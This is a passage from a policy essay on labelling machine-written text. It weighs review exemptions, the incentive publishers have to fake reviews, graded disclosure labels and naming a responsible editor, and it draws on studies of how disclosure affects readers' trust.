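The Commission's strict definition addresses part of this problem. An editor who knows the subject and has time to look up each fact is better placed to catch errors than Wen's hurried evaluators, and "check the facts" is a more useful instruction than "approve this text". But nobody seems to have tested how many errors editors catch under these conditions, and the exemption doesn't depend on the number.

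If reviewed text needs no label, publishers also have a reason to fake the review. Suppose a label costs a publisher €80 per article in lost readers, a fact-check costs €60, and a quick glance costs €5. An honest publisher pays for the fact-check, so readers' dislike of the label leads to better articles. A dishonest one glances at the text, calls that a review and saves €55. The more readers dislike the label, the more publishers gain by avoiding it, whether the review is real or fake.

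Regulators could make it riskier to pretend to review articles by asking for the fact-checking notes on a few chosen at random. Publishers could test their own reviewers by adding drafts with known errors to the normal workload and removing those drafts before publication. Neither method requires a log of every review, which the code's drafters decided against.

### Universal labels, degrees of AI use or a named person

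The case for labelling all machine-written text is that the rule is simple, since nobody has to decide whether an article concerns the public interest or whether the text was reviewed thoroughly enough. If nearly everyone complied, readers could also assume that unlabelled text was written by a person. And if most writers disclosed some AI use, each might stand out less and lose less trust, though no experiment has yet shown this.

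But a universal labeling rule would cover private messages, where disclosure reduces trust the most and concealment is hardest to detect. Honest senders would lose trust, while others would pass off machine-written text as their own. Labels on almost everything would also be easy to ignore. The European Commission already warns of "banner blindness" from repeated notices about chatbots.

Labels that describe the degree of AI use would correct the assumption that Altay and Gilardi identified and tell readers more of what they want to know. Fang and colleagues found that people considered disclosure more necessary when the writer couldn't have produced the text without AI, had made few changes to its output, or seemed to have let it lead the writing. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose that conferences require disclosure for some tasks, such as proposing hypotheses, recommend it for others, such as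 writing code, and leave it optional for polishing text.

Authors who use more detailed labels won't necessarily lose less trust, since Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even when people had used AI only for proofreading. A milder label can also reassure readers too much, as "human with AI assistance" did in Nahar's experiment. Outsiders can't easily check whether a detailed label is accurate, even with a watermark test.

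A publisher could instead name a person who is responsible for the text, whether or not AI wrote it. Readers would then know whom to ask about a mistake, including one in human-written text. A missing name is easier to notice than undisclosed AI use. Authors would also have less reason to lie, since signing an article doesn't reveal whether they used AI. In Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey, 71% of researchers wanted authors to accept responsibility in their disclosures, but only 23% of the ICLR disclosures did so.

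The signature is worth little if the person who signs can't check the text or faces no consequences when it is wrong. A publisher's contact address in its terms and conditions satisfies the EU's guidelines but gives readers little reason to trust the text. A named editor beside the headline, who has checked the facts and must correct mistakes, would give them more reason.

Readers can't learn from a name whether the sender of an apology chose the words, or what part a model played in an experiment. There is a good case for naming a responsible person in news and safety information, where readers mainly need accurate facts, even when the text also has an AI label. Research papers need an account of what the AI did as well as a name, because other scientists have to judge the method. No legal rule is likely to work well for private apologies, and recipients who want to know how the sender wrote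 one will usually have to ask.
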